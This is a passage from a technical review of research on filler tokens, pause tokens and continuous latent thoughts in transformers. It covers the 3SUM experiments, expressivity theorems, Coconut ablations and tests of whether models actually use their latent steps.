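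If pauses helped only through training, the benefit should remain when the prompt contains none. In Goyal and colleagues' results, whether it does depends on the task. Pause pretraining alone produced 1.2 of the 1.7 points gained on CoQA and 0.8 of the 0.9 on PhysicalIQA, so better training could explain most of the benefit on those tasks. On SQuAD it produced only 2.0 of the 19.5 points, and the rest appeared only when the model also had pauses in finetuning and before its answer.

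## 2024: filler tokens on problems that need them

The null results of 2023 left open whether filler would help on problems that split into parallel parts. Pfau and colleagues built two artificial tasks of this kind and trained small transformers on them to find out which problems benefit from filler and what training data a model needs to learn to use it. In some runs the final answer was the only informative target, so these runs were an early test of answer-only training.

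### 3SUM and 2SUM-Transform

In 3SUM, the model receives a list of tuples of digits and has to decide whether any three of them sum to zero in every digit. Addition is modulo 10, which keeps only the last digit of each sum, so 7 + 5 gives 2. For a list x₁, …, xₙ, the answer is "True" if there are three different positions i, j and k with

x_i + x_j + x_k = 0 (mod 10).

Take the list A05 B75 C22 D13, where each letter labels a tuple and A05 stands for (0, 5). Four tuples form six pairs:

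| Pair | Sum | Tuple that would complete it | In the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 70 | 30 | no |
| A and C | 27 | 83 | no |
| A and D | 18 | 92 | no |
| B and C | 97 | 13 | yes, D |
| B and D | 88 | 22 | yes, C |
| C and D | 35 | 75 | yes, B |

B, C and D sum to zero in both digits, so the answer is "True". The triple appears three times because each of its three pairs leads to it.

A list of n tuples contains n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, or 220 when n is 12. Attention is poorly suited to checking triples directly, because each attention score compares only two positions. Filler tokens avoid this problem by giving every pair of tuples its own position. In one layer, a dot can attend to its two tuples and add them. In the next, it can attend to the tuple that would complete the sum, if the list contains one, which again compares only two positions. The answer position then attends to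 the dots to check whether any has a match. The dots work in parallel, so the method takes three layers of attention however long the list is.

One dot per pair is enough in principle. The experiments used about two per pair because each dot replaced one token of written reasoning. A list of 14 items, which has 91 pairs, took 184 dots.

In the second task, 2SUM-Transform, the model has to count the pairs in a list that sum to zero. A standard transformer can do this in one forward pass, so Pfau and colleagues disguised the list by shifting every digit. The last input token is the key, the only token that identifies which of ten sets of shifts they applied. Because of the causal mask, the model has to process the whole list before the key is available. The filler repeats the disguised numbers with a dot after each, which gives the model a second set of positions that can attend to both the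 numbers and the key.

### Results with mixed training data

The 34-million-parameter model was a scaled-down Llama with four layers and six attention heads per layer. To save computation, Pfau and colleagues fed it each tuple as a single vector that encoded its digits and its place in the list. For 3SUM, they trained it on ten million examples, half with dots and half with written pair sums such as "AB 70 AC 27".

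With lists of six three-digit tuples, the model learned the task with or without filler. With lists of twelve, it reached 100% with dots. Models trained to answer immediately were trained for longer but reached 66%, which Pfau and colleagues describe as nearly random. The gap also depends on the number of digits. It appeared with three-digit tuples in lists of ten, but lists of eight needed six-digit tuples to show it.

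On 2SUM-Transform, accuracy was 93.6% with filler tokens, 78.7% without them and 95.1% with written reasoning. Filler therefore gave about nine tenths of the benefit of writing the steps out. Always guessing the most common count would score 63%. The three accuracies are each the best of five runs, and the runs varied considerably.

Pfau and colleagues tested whether the dots held information relevant to the answer. They took a model trained on lists of 14, froze everything except its final attention layer, and retrained that layer to answer with fewer dots, separately for each number. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. That fits the proposed method, since the model had about twice as many dots as pairs.

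A retrained layer might do some of the computation itself, so the researchers repeated the procedure on a model trained with lists of ten single digits, which a transformer can solve without filler. On these lists, the retrained layer reached 100% accuracy with only 2% of the dots, so extra dots don't automatically raise accuracy. This control task is much easier, though, so it is weak evidence of how much a retrained layer could compute by itself on a hard list. The steady rise in accuracy on the hard lists is still good evidence that the frozen dots carried partial results. A transplant test between two lists would have tested more directly whether the answer depended on them.

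### Dots without written sums, and with the wrong kind of reasoning

Every successful filler model had step supervision from the written half of its data. Pfau and colleagues changed that half in two ablations, which show how much the models depended on it.

In the first, Pfau and colleagues removed the written reasoning and trained only on sequences with dots, using lists of 14 three-digit tuples. This left "True" or "False" as the only informative target. Accuracy stayed at about 71% from all three random initialisations, which they report is the same level that models reach without filler. The task suited the dots, but training on the answer did not lead the model to use them.

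Written reasoning provided far more supervision. One pass through ten million filler sequences provides ten million true-or-false targets. If half of those sequences contain written reasoning, the model also trains on results for 91 pairs in each of five million lists, which adds about 455 million targets. Each of these specifies the partial result at a particular position.

The second ablation kept written reasoning but changed its form. The new text works through only the triples whose first digits sum to 0 modulo 10. In the list A15 B75 C22 D13, A, B and C qualify because 1 + 7 + 2 is 10, but their second digits sum to 12, which is 2 modulo 10. B, C and D also qualify, and their second digits sum to 10, so the answer is "True". Pfau and colleagues call this instance-adaptive reasoning because what the model writes next depends on what it has already found.

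This kind of serial reasoning is hard to transfer to dots. The pair sums always come in the same order, so a dot's position determines which pair the model should handle there. With four tuples, for example, the fifth result always belongs to B and D. In the serial version, the content at a given position changes from list to list. Which triple a dot should handle depends on which earlier triples qualified, so the model would have to compute that first.

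In eight of nine runs, models trained on a mixture of dots and serial reasoning did no better with dots than models without filler, even though they trained for ten passes through the data instead of five. The ninth run, on lists of ten, scored above 95%, but it still scored 93.0% with only a tenth of its dots, so the model probably made little use of them. None of the nine runs is therefore a clear case of a model learning from serial reasoning to compute across its filler.

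Most reasoning people write down is closer to the serial kind. A language model trained on it would have to discover a parallel method that its training text doesn't demonstrate, and the 3SUM results provide no evidence that this happens easily.

The three filler-only runs are solid evidence that filler-only training can fail where training with pair sums works, but they don't show that it must fail. The measurement is fairly precise, since 2,000 test examples give a standard error of only about one percentage point. The small number of runs is a bigger limitation. If half of all initialisations succeeded, three failures in a row would still occur one time in eight. Pfau and colleagues also used default training settings without tuning them, and ran this ablation at only one list length and one model size. Lists of ten would have been an easier test, and they already show a gap between filler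 and no filler. A larger model, or training that starts with short lists, might also do better.

### Reading the dots

In *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Bharadwaj (2024) tried to read the hidden steps directly. He trained a model of the same design on lists of seven three-digit tuples, half with dots and half with serial written reasoning, and applied the logit lens at each layer. In the first two layers, the most likely tokens were mostly numbers. Dots began to appear at layer 3 and dominated at layer 4, with the numbers often ranked second. Bharadwaj concludes that the model carries out the reasoning in its early layers and then overwrites it with dots to match the expected output.

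The numbers in second place could have a simpler explanation. Half of the training sequences continued with written reasoning at that point, so a model that still gives the written format some probability will rank a reasoning token just below the dot. Bharadwaj also decoded whole chains of reasoning by replacing each dot with the next most likely token. His procedure fed that token back into the model, which could have switched the model to the written format it had also learned. The recovered text may therefore be reasoning that the model produced only during this decoding, not when it ran on dots as usual.

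The task was also probably too easy to require filler, since Pfau and colleagues found no gap for three-digit tuples even in lists of eight. Almost all of their own serial runs failed to use the dots. The frozen-model experiment is therefore better evidence of computation in the filler than the logit-lens readings.

### What filler lets a transformer express

The ablations test what transformers learn to do with filler tokens during training, while complexity theory covers which problems they could solve with filler if someone chose their weights by hand.

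The theory compares transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each compute one bit from their inputs. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve when the number of layers stays fixed as the input length n grows, and the number of gates grows no faster than some power of n. The gates can be AND, OR, NOT and threshold gates, which output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1. Transformers resemble these circuits because they also have a fixed number of layers, and attention can count by averaging over positions. Adding a polynomial number of filler tokens keeps a transformer within TC⁰ because the matching circuit gains gates but no layers. If, as theorists believe, problems such as deciding whether two points in a graph are connected lie outside TC⁰, a transformer with this much filler still cannot solve them.

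Within TC⁰, filler should help with statements that contain many nested quantifiers. 3SUM has three, since its statement is that there exist i, j and k such that the tuples sum to zero. Pfau and colleagues argued that n^k filler tokens are enough for a statement with k nested quantifiers, since each token can represent one combination of values. They left open whether filler lets a transformer solve every problem in TC⁰.

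Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that it does, for an idealised transformer whose attention averages only over the highest-scoring positions. Padding is their word for filler. Suppose a statement has two variables, i and j, each ranging over positions 0 to 9. The construction uses 100 padding tokens, one for each pair of values. Token 37 stands for i = 3 and j = 7, which the model computes by dividing 37 by ten. It then retrieves the inputs at those positions and checks the claim about them.

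The model checks whether a suitable j exists for i = 3 by averaging the results at the ten tokens that share that i. If the claim holds for just one of them, the average is 0.1. The model compares the average with a threshold of 1/(2n), here 0.05, so a single success is enough. The threshold is 0.95 when the claim must hold for every j. Each further level of nesting takes one more layer. Merrill and Sabharwal also handle quantifiers of the form "for most pairs of positions", and logic with these quantifiers describes exactly the problems in TC⁰.

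The general construction uses one token for every assignment of the variables, so three variables over a list of 14 would take 14³ = 2,744 tokens. Pfau and colleagues needed only 184 dots because the second attention layer in their method searches for the third tuple. On a prompt of 1,000 tokens, even two variables would take a million padding tokens.

*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) reaches a similar result by building the circuit into the sequence. Each pause token represents a gate or a wire, and the position encodings specify which gates the wires connect. One transformer layer copies the gates' values onto the wires, and the next layer combines those values at the following gates, so two transformer layers reproduce one layer of the circuit.

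The results depend on numerical precision, the number of bits the model uses for each number. If this grows with the logarithm of the input length, a model with pause tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. If it stays constant, the model can solve those in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no threshold gates. AC⁰ excludes parity, the problem of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones.

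For constant precision, London and Kanade also prove that pause tokens let transformers compute more functions. Without them, a transformer on n inputs can compute only what a circuit whose size is bounded by some fixed power of n can, and AC⁰ contains functions that require larger circuits. The simplest version of the proof allows different weights for every input length. For logarithmic precision, they could not prove that transformers without pause tokens are unable to compute everything in TC⁰. Such a proof would need strong lower bounds on the size of threshold circuits, a long-standing open problem.

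### Does 3SUM need filler?

The theoretical case that 3SUM is hard without filler goes back to *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023). It compares two tasks: finding whether each number in a list is cancelled by one other number (Match2) or by two others together (Match3). A single attention head can solve Match2, but a single layer can't solve Match3 unless its number of heads or the size of its vectors grows as a power of the list's length. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) proves a similar limit for one-layer transformers on Match3.

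For transformers with several layers, Sanford and colleagues offer only a conjecture. The model in the 3SUM experiments had four layers, so there is no proof that it needed dots. Pfau and colleagues mention in a footnote that, by a rough capacity estimate from that earlier work, a transformer with 10 million parameters could solve 3SUM on lists of up to 10,000 numbers. They call the estimate unrealistic because it doesn't account for the constraints of learning.

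That reservation also affects how to read their main result. They argue that the models without filler tokens failed on long lists because they lacked expressive capacity, since the same architecture could learn short ones. But longer lists are also harder to learn, and twelve tuples are far below the estimated limit, so training may also have contributed to the failure.

In *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025), standard attention was consistently less accurate on Match3 than methods that process three positions at once, even with more data and more layers. This result fits the conjecture. But the models were again trained, so the lower accuracy could reflect a limit on what standard attention can express or on what it learns.

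### What looping adds

Filler tokens can't substitute for layers. London and Kanade prove that, at constant precision, however many layers a model has, some deeper model with a fixed number of layers can solve more problems, even when both have a polynomial number of pause tokens. Looping a model's layers can supply the extra depth.

Merrill and Sabharwal show that transformers with polynomial padding and a number of loops proportional to (log n)^d, where n is the input length, can solve exactly the problems in TC^d. This class is defined like TC⁰, except that the circuit's depth may grow as (log n)^d.

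Graph connectivity shows why logarithmic growth in the number of loops is enough for some problems that seem to require many steps. If the model has found which pairs of points are connected by paths of at most four edges, in the next loop it can join two such paths wherever they share an endpoint, and so find all connections of up to eight edges. Because the maximum length doubles with every loop, ten loops cover paths of up to 1,024 edges, while following such a path one edge at a time could take over a thousand. Padding provides the space to track many pairs and midpoints at once.

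Allowing any fixed power d gives the class NC, the problems that parallel computers can solve quickly. With a written chain of thought of polynomial length, a model can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which is a larger class than NC unless the two turn out to be the same. But it has to produce the chain's tokens one after another, whereas a padded model processes all its positions together in each loop.

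These theorems concern models whose number of loops grows with the length of the input. A model that always runs 32 loops has constant depth and stays within TC⁰, although its extra layers may still be very useful on inputs of practical length.

The proofs use idealised attention, but *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) shows that the results also hold for the softmax attention of real transformers. It also shows that larger hidden vectors add no expressive power once each position has enough bits to be uniquely identified. Numerical precision and depth do change the class of problems these transformers can solve. At constant precision, more looping moves them through the corresponding AC classes, which lack threshold gates.

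### From expressible to learned

Like the pause-token theorem of Goyal and colleagues, these results prove only that suitable weights exist. The constructions give reason to doubt that training would find them. London and Kanade put a complete wiring diagram in the position encodings, while a model trained on answers starts with dots that have no assigned role.

In their own experiment, they trained two-layer transformers to compute the parity of strings of 20 to 300 bits, with and without pause tokens. When only the final prediction contributed to the loss, no model did better than chance at any length, even with one pause token per bit.

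The models learned only after London and Kanade added hints to the loss, which trained the j-th pause token to predict whether the string contained at least j ones. These hints supply an intermediate step, since alternately adding and subtracting them gives the parity. For 10110, which contains three ones, the correct hints are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, and 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 + 0 = 1, so the parity is odd.

With these hints, models with pause tokens did best. Models without pause tokens or a causal mask were almost perfect up to about 200 bits, while models with the mask but no pause tokens fell to chance by 100 bits. Different hints may explain part of the masked models' weaker performance. A causally masked model can't count all the ones until it reaches the final bit, so at each position it received the parity of the string so far, which may well be harder to learn. The models without a mask had the same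 hints as the pause models, so they are the fairer comparison, and pause tokens had a smaller advantage over them.

Parity is an extreme example of a problem that is hard to learn from answers alone. Suppose the answer depends on three particular bits and the model has found two of them. On random strings it is still right only half the time, because the third bit is as likely to reverse the answer as to leave it unchanged. The loss therefore doesn't show that the model is close. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, prove a version of this for a one-layer transformer. Without intermediate supervision, any gradient-based method with finite precision and a finite number of samples needs many updates. If the loss includes the intermediate parities and training supplies the correct earlier steps, one update is enough.

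*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) conjectures that the difficulty is more general, and that models writing intermediate tokens without direct supervision on them still can't efficiently learn problems where no small group of input tokens reveals anything useful about the answer. Filler differs in that the model doesn't choose the tokens, but its training also lacks direct supervision on the intermediate computation.

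3SUM is a less extreme case than parity, because three tuples that sum to zero are enough to determine the answer. Partial progress is therefore rewarded, but only slightly. In a list of 14 with a single matching triple, a given pair has only about a 1 in 30 chance of belonging to that triple. A dot that only adds its two tuples doesn't help until a later layer searches for the third and the answer position reads the result. The theory of parity makes the filler-only failure on 3SUM unsurprising, but it doesn't prove that longer or better training would also fail.

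The gap between what transformers can express and what they learn appears to be common even without filler. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared seven theories of what transformers can do with experiments on 19 kinds of task. TC⁰ contains 17 of these, so a theory based on it predicts that they are easy. A four-layer transformer trained from scratch learned eight of the 17 well enough to count as solved as inputs grew. Across the seven theories, predictions that a task would be hard were much more accurate than predictions that it would be easy.

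Some of those failures may be limits of the architecture, because TC⁰ is only an upper bound on what a transformer without padding can compute. The failure on parity looks like a training problem, since the models couldn't fit even their training examples.

Altabaa and colleagues also found that large pretrained models behave differently from small ones trained from scratch. Small transformers learned to identify the majority bit, while none of the five pretrained models could do this on the longest inputs without written reasoning. The reverse was true for checking whether a graph contains a given edge. Results from small models trained on synthetic data therefore may not show what pretraining teaches about filler. Pfau and colleagues expected large models to start using filler if natural text contained enough parallel problems and parallel demonstrations of how to solve them. Brauer and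 colleagues later measured gains from filler in large open models.

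## From December 2024: continuous thoughts without step supervision

Dummy tokens gave poor results under an answer-only loss, but continuous thoughts, which also add serial depth, might do better. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained models to use continuous thoughts with a method called Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought), which relies on a curriculum of written reasoning. They also trained models without the curriculum and models without the thoughts to measure what each contributes.

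### How Coconut trains its thoughts

A marker after the question switches the model from text to continuous thoughts, and a second marker switches it back. Training begins with ordinary written reasoning and then replaces the steps with thoughts, starting from the first. One GSM8k-style problem asks how much a man pays per year to have his grass cut. In the written solution, the grass grows 2 inches between cuts, which takes 4 months, so he needs 3 cuts a year, which cost $300. With two thoughts per step, training on this problem goes as follows.

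| Stage | What follows the question |
|---|---|
| Initial | Four written steps, answer |
| 1 | 2 thoughts, last three steps, answer |
| 2 | 4 thoughts, last two steps, answer |
| 3 | 6 thoughts, last step, answer |
| Final | 6 thoughts, answer |

Let x be the question, y the answer, s_{k+1}, …, s_n the steps that are still in writing at stage k, and h₁, …, h_m the thoughts. The loss at that stage is

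L_k = −log P(s_{k+1}, …, s_n, y | x, h₁, …, h_m).

This loss has no term for the thoughts themselves. As Hao and colleagues point out, it rewards a thought for helping to predict the later steps, whether or not the thought resembles the step it replaced. The curriculum is still a detailed form of step supervision. At stage 1, the next written step, 2 / 0.5 = 4, begins with the result of the step just removed, so the thoughts have to supply that result almost immediately. The model trains on the answer alone only in the final stage.

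### Removing the curriculum and the thoughts

Hao and colleagues finetuned GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on GSM8k, ProntoQA and ProsQA. For GSM8k, they used about 386,000 synthetic training problems. ProntoQA asks whether a statement about made-up categories is true or false. ProsQA gives the model a list of facts, such as "Tom is a terpus" and "Every terpus is a brimpus", and asks which of two categories Tom belongs to. An average ProsQA problem contains 36 such facts, and the shortest chain to the answer uses about four of them.

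Their results, given as percentages, separate the effect of the training signal from the effect of the kind of extra step. The answer-only models trained in the final format from the start.

| Training | Extra steps | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | None | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Answer only | Pause tokens | 16.4 | 77.7 | 75.9 |
| Answer only | Continuous thoughts | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |
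| Curriculum | None | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| Curriculum | Pause tokens | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Curriculum | Continuous thoughts | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Written reasoning throughout | None | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |

Under an answer-only loss, neither continuous thoughts nor pause tokens helped on any task. On ProntoQA, the model with continuous thoughts scored close to chance. A model that made no use of the thoughts should have matched the 93.8% accuracy of direct answering, so the extra steps made this task harder to learn. Results with pause tokens were erratic on the same task, with a spread of 21 points.

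The full Coconut model has the same architecture and ends its training on the same answer-only loss, yet it scores 34.1% on GSM8k, compared with 14.4% for the version trained only on answers. The network could therefore compute something useful in its thoughts. Answer-only training didn't produce that computation from ordinary pretrained weights, but a model that had first learned it from written steps could keep it under an answer-only loss.

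On GSM8k, Coconut gains 17.6 points over direct answering. The curriculum with no extra steps accounts for 5.1 of them, adding pause tokens brings another 2.5, and replacing the pause tokens with continuous thoughts brings the remaining 10.0. On ProsQA, the curriculum alone accounts for 18.8 of the 20.3 points gained.

### Why pause tokens nearly match continuous thoughts

On the two logic tasks, pause tokens under the curriculum come within half a point of continuous thoughts. The model with no extra steps does almost as well, so this result doesn't show that parallel width is as good as serial depth. The network seems to have learned from the curriculum to solve these problems in a single forward pass, so neither kind of extra step could add much. Hao and colleagues likewise suggest that computational capacity may not be the bottleneck on these tasks. GSM8k is the only one of the three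 tasks where the extra serial depth made a large difference.

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* by retraining both kinds of model and removing the extra steps at inference. On ProsQA, accuracy hardly changed, going from 98.0% to 97.8% for Coconut and from 95.4% to 95.6% for the pause model. On GSM8k, accuracy fell from 35.7% to 7.7% for Coconut and from 26.4% to 21.4% for the pause model.

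The fall to 7.7% overstates what the thoughts contribute, because a GPT-2 trained to answer directly gets about 16%. Much of the fall probably reflects an unfamiliar format. But Aswal and colleagues also ran the model on a corrupted question and restored the thoughts from the original question. On GSM8k, restoring all the thoughts brought Coconut's output closer to the original than restoring the question positions did. On ProsQA, restoring the thoughts had almost no effect.

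The same comparison weakens Hao and colleagues' interpretation of the thoughts as a breadth-first search, which keeps several paths open and drops the bad ones later. They based it on an experiment that stopped Coconut after one or two thoughts on ProsQA, made it continue in writing, and looked at the probability of each category it might name next. In one example, the most likely category after the first thought had a probability of 0.33. After the second, the model gave 0.87 to a category on a different branch.

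Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in the pause model, which has no recurrence. One simple explanation is the curriculum, which at stage k trains the model to write step k + 1 straight after k extra steps. The probabilities may reflect that training whether or not the model searches in its thoughts.

Coconut's advantage also shrank in larger models. With one thought per step, it raised GSM8k accuracy over direct answering from 26.0% to 31.7% in Llama 3.2 3B and from 42.2% to 43.6% in Llama 3 8B. On Qwen3-8B, *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) reports 76.1% for Coconut and 33.7% for pause tokens. That gap measures the effect of recurrence only if both models trained on the same written steps.

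Adding more thoughts didn't reliably improve accuracy either. In GPT-2, accuracy rose as thoughts per step increased from zero to two, then dropped slightly at three, where the training loss spiked at the start of a new stage. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026), Coconut's accuracy stayed between 31% and 34% as the total number of thoughts rose from 6 to 21.

### What happens to the gradient

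In *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) investigated why answer-only training fails. They gave GPT-2 six continuous thoughts and trained it on the same synthetic GSM8k problems with an answer-only loss. The model had already been trained on written solutions for 11 passes through the data, so it could already solve such problems in writing and only had to learn to do the work in its continuous thoughts.

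Chen and colleagues measured the gradient norm ‖∂L/∂h_t‖ at each thought h_t, where L is the loss. It was large at the first thought and small at the other five. The validation loss fell early in training, then levelled off and rose again. They conclude that the model found a shortcut through the first thought, and that the later thoughts never received enough gradient signal to take over part of the computation.

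Chen and colleagues also tracked the average hidden states of the thoughts from epoch to epoch, projected onto their main directions of variation. The states moved away from the region where the embeddings of written reasoning lie. They call this "drift" and regard it as the second half of the failure.

The accuracies below are the best that each model reached.

| Training of GPT-2 | Accuracy (%) |
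|---|---|
| Direct answer, no thoughts | 18.7 |
| Six thoughts, answer-only loss | 18.3 |
| Thoughts added one at a time, answer-only loss | 18.7 |
| Six thoughts, answer loss plus reconstruction of the written steps | 18.2 |
| Thoughts replace written steps, as in Coconut | 31.2 |
| The same, plus reconstruction of the written steps | 34.9 |
| Written reasoning throughout | 43.1 |

In an appendix that repeats the comparison, Llama 3.2 1B scored 33.8% on the same problems with thoughts and an answer-only loss, 33.0% with direct answers and 60.2% with written reasoning. The 0.8-point difference between the first two is within the noise for 1,319 test problems. On ProntoQA, thoughts trained on answers alone scored 78.6%, the same as direct answering, while thoughts that replaced written steps scored 97.4%. The near-chance result that Hao and colleagues had on ProntoQA didn't recur, but thoughts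 trained on answers alone still brought no benefit.

### Is the small gradient a cause or a result?

A small gradient at a thought means that small changes to the thought barely affect the answer, which nearly means that the model doesn't use it. Training also relies on this gradient for every update it makes through that thought. Measuring the gradient therefore can't show whether a weak gradient kept the model from learning to use the later thoughts, or whether the gradient shrank after the model found another way to get the answer.

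The peak at the first thought is evidence against the simple explanation that the signal fades on its way back along the chain. If it did, the first thought would receive the least, since it is furthest from the answer. Each thought gets gradient directly from the answer, through attention, and also through the thoughts that follow it. Suppose the direct part is 1 for every thought, and each thought adds half of its total gradient to the previous one. From first to sixth, the gradients would be 1.97, 1.94, 1.88, 1.75, 1.5 and 1, a gentle slope with no distinct peak at the first thought.

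The first thought may stand out because it is the easiest to use. The model computes it from ordinary text, right after reading the question, while every later thought comes from an input unlike anything in its pretraining.

When Chen and colleagues added the thoughts one at a time under an answer-only loss, the best accuracy was still 18.7%. The chain was very short in the early stages, so its length is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Gradual training can work if the problems also get harder along the way. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) describes a model that learned from answers alone on such a schedule, whereas training at full difficulty and full depth from the start reached only 47.8%.

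In the other control, a second network had to reconstruct the text of each written step from the corresponding thought. This gave every thought its own detailed training signal, but accuracy was 18.2% and the gradient still peaked at the first thought. Training a thought to hold the right information doesn't make the model use that information for the answer.

These controls suggest that the small gradient results largely from disuse. The small gradient probably also helps perpetuate the disuse, as the attention formulas predict for any position with little weight. A stronger test would block the answer from attending to the question and the first thought, so that the model has to rely on the later thoughts.

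Larger updates do help once nearby text provides a training signal for a continuous thought. In the Coconut-style runs, Chen and colleagues reset the optimizer's running averages whenever a thought replaced a written step. The gradients jumped at those points. Accuracy reached 31.2% with the resets, compared with 24.7% without them.

The evidence on drift is weaker. A thought doesn't have to resemble the embeddings of words to be useful, and nothing keeps an unused thought in place while training changes the weights that produce it. The late rise in validation loss could also be ordinary overfitting over 25 passes through the data.

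Chen and colleagues go further and argue that accuracy is bounded by how well a probe can reconstruct the written steps from the thoughts. One of their own models doesn't fit this. They trained it on the curriculum while also pulling each thought towards the average embedding of its written step. Its thoughts were the hardest to decode, but it scored 23.2%, better than any of their models trained on answers without the curriculum.

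### Shortcuts under weak and strong supervision

Step supervision raises accuracy, but the ProsQA results show that a model can reach high accuracy without using its thoughts. In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared four methods to see how this depends on the kind of supervision.

Two of them, Coconut and CODI, count as weakly supervised. CODI trains on the answer and also pushes the model's hidden state just before the answer towards the state it would have after written reasoning. The strongly supervised methods give every thought a target. The version of SIM-CoT tested here extends CODI with a loss for reconstructing each written step from its thought. CoLaR trains its thoughts to match averages over groups of five written tokens.

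Cui and colleagues first varied the number of thoughts at inference. On ProsQA, every method except CoLaR was about as accurate without thoughts as with them. On GSM8k, CODI in Llama 3.2 1B still solved around 30% of problems without thoughts, while CoLaR's accuracy fell almost to zero.

They then added random noise to the latent embedding after the latent steps were complete and before the model answered. The noise was over a hundred times larger than the embedding. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B without and with noise.

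| Method | Supervision of thoughts | GSM8k | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | Weak | 37.0 / 20.6 | 99.4 / 99.4 |
| CODI | Weak | 55.6 / 27.5 | 100.0 / 99.6 |
| SIM-CoT | Strong | 56.0 / 10.1 | 100.0 / 97.6 |
| CoLaR | Strong | 25.2 / 3.3 | 98.2 / 60.9 |
| Written reasoning | – | 61.7 / 0.0 | 90.6 / 0.4 |

CODI and SIM-CoT are the cleanest comparison because SIM-CoT is CODI plus a target for each thought. Without noise, their accuracy on GSM8k is nearly the same. With noise, CODI keeps about half of its accuracy and SIM-CoT keeps less than a fifth, so the extra targets evidently made the model rely more on its thoughts without making it more accurate. But on ProsQA, SIM-CoT lost only 2.4 points with noise, so strong supervision doesn't reliably prevent the shortcut. In GPT-2, the two groups hardly differ on GSM8k, where all four methods fell below 9% with noise.

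Noise this large can also break a model's output, so a large drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that reasoning was lost. With written reasoning, ProsQA accuracy dropped to 0.4%, far below the 50% expected from picking one of the two options at random, so the noise must have stopped that model from producing valid answers. High accuracy under noise is easier to interpret, because it shows that the model didn't need the corrupted state.

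Coconut's curriculum may encourage the shortcut. At every stage the loss covers the final answer as well as the next step, so training always rewards a direct route from question to answer. Cui and colleagues trained GPT-2 with two changes: they scored only the next step in the early stages, and they mixed examples from earlier stages into later ones. With both changes, ProsQA accuracy was 93.6% without noise and 4.4% with it. With either change alone, accuracy stayed above 93% under noise. The unmodified model's accuracy under noise was either 89.0% or 97.8%, because the figures in the paper's main text and appendix differ.

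Mixing in examples from earlier training stages also raised Coconut's GSM8k accuracy from 34.1% to 41.1%, close to the 43.6% achieved with written reasoning. Later stages seem to have overwritten some of what the model had learned from text.

### What disappears with the written steps

Tests on a finished model can't show when the shortcut arose. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) followed it through training in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, using small edits to ProsQA problems. Suppose Tom is a terpus, every terpus is a brimpus and every brimpus is a lempus, and the question is whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. Changing the last fact to "Every brimpus is a scrompus" reverses the answer. The 500 test examples yielded 405 pairs of problems, and a search program confirmed that each edit reversed the answer.

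They measured how often a model that answers the original problem correctly switches to the new correct answer after the edit. At the checkpoints with the best validation accuracy, the rate was 72.5% for GPT-2 with written reasoning, 16.6% for Coconut, 3.8% for CODI and 0.3% for direct answering. Coconut was the most accurate of the four on the original problems.

CODI ignored the edits from the start of training. Coconut followed most of them at first but stopped doing so as it became more accurate.

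| Epoch | Thoughts | Correct on original (%) | Pairs where the model follows the edit | Pairs where it keeps the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 | 79.5 | 220 | 41 |
| 16 | 3 | 83.7 | 128 | 157 |
| 20 | 3 | 90.6 | 104 | 240 |
| 30 | 5 | 96.8 | 78 | 312 |
| 48 | 6 | 96.5 | 65 | 326 |

The biggest change came between epochs 15 and 16, when a third thought replaced the third written step. Problems with three-step solutions then lost their last written step, and responses to edits dropped most on those problems. When Jin and colleagues kept the model at two thoughts for six more epochs, the drop came six epochs later. Two more training seeds showed the same drop. The optimizer restarted at every epoch, including those with no drop, so the restarts alone can't explain the drop.

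To check whether the edited problems were simply unfamiliar to the model, the researchers also made edits that left the answer unchanged. Late in training, the model got 96.8% of these right, compared with 20.9% when the edit changed the answer. This rules out a general failure on edited text. But a model that ignored the edits would also pass this control, so the result doesn't show whether the model still follows the path.

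Replacing the thoughts with noise of the same size changed 13.9% of answers at epoch 6, 6.5% at epoch 15 and none at epoch 48. Similarly, swapping thoughts between the original and edited versions of a problem changed only 2 of 2,430 answers, whether the swap covered the first two thoughts or all of them.

The thoughts thus had little influence even at epoch 15, when the model still followed about two thirds of the edits, probably mainly through the steps it still wrote out. Once those steps were gone, the model could meet the training objective by answering directly, without tracing the path anywhere.

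To test this, Jin and colleagues restored a target in place of each written step. Each thought was now trained to predict, through the output layer, the first token of the category that the missing step would have reached. At the end of training, the model followed 30% of edits, compared with 10% in an otherwise identical run, and was also more accurate. The 30% is still far below the rate with written reasoning. Replaying examples from earlier stages helped only when the model could write some of its steps at inference.

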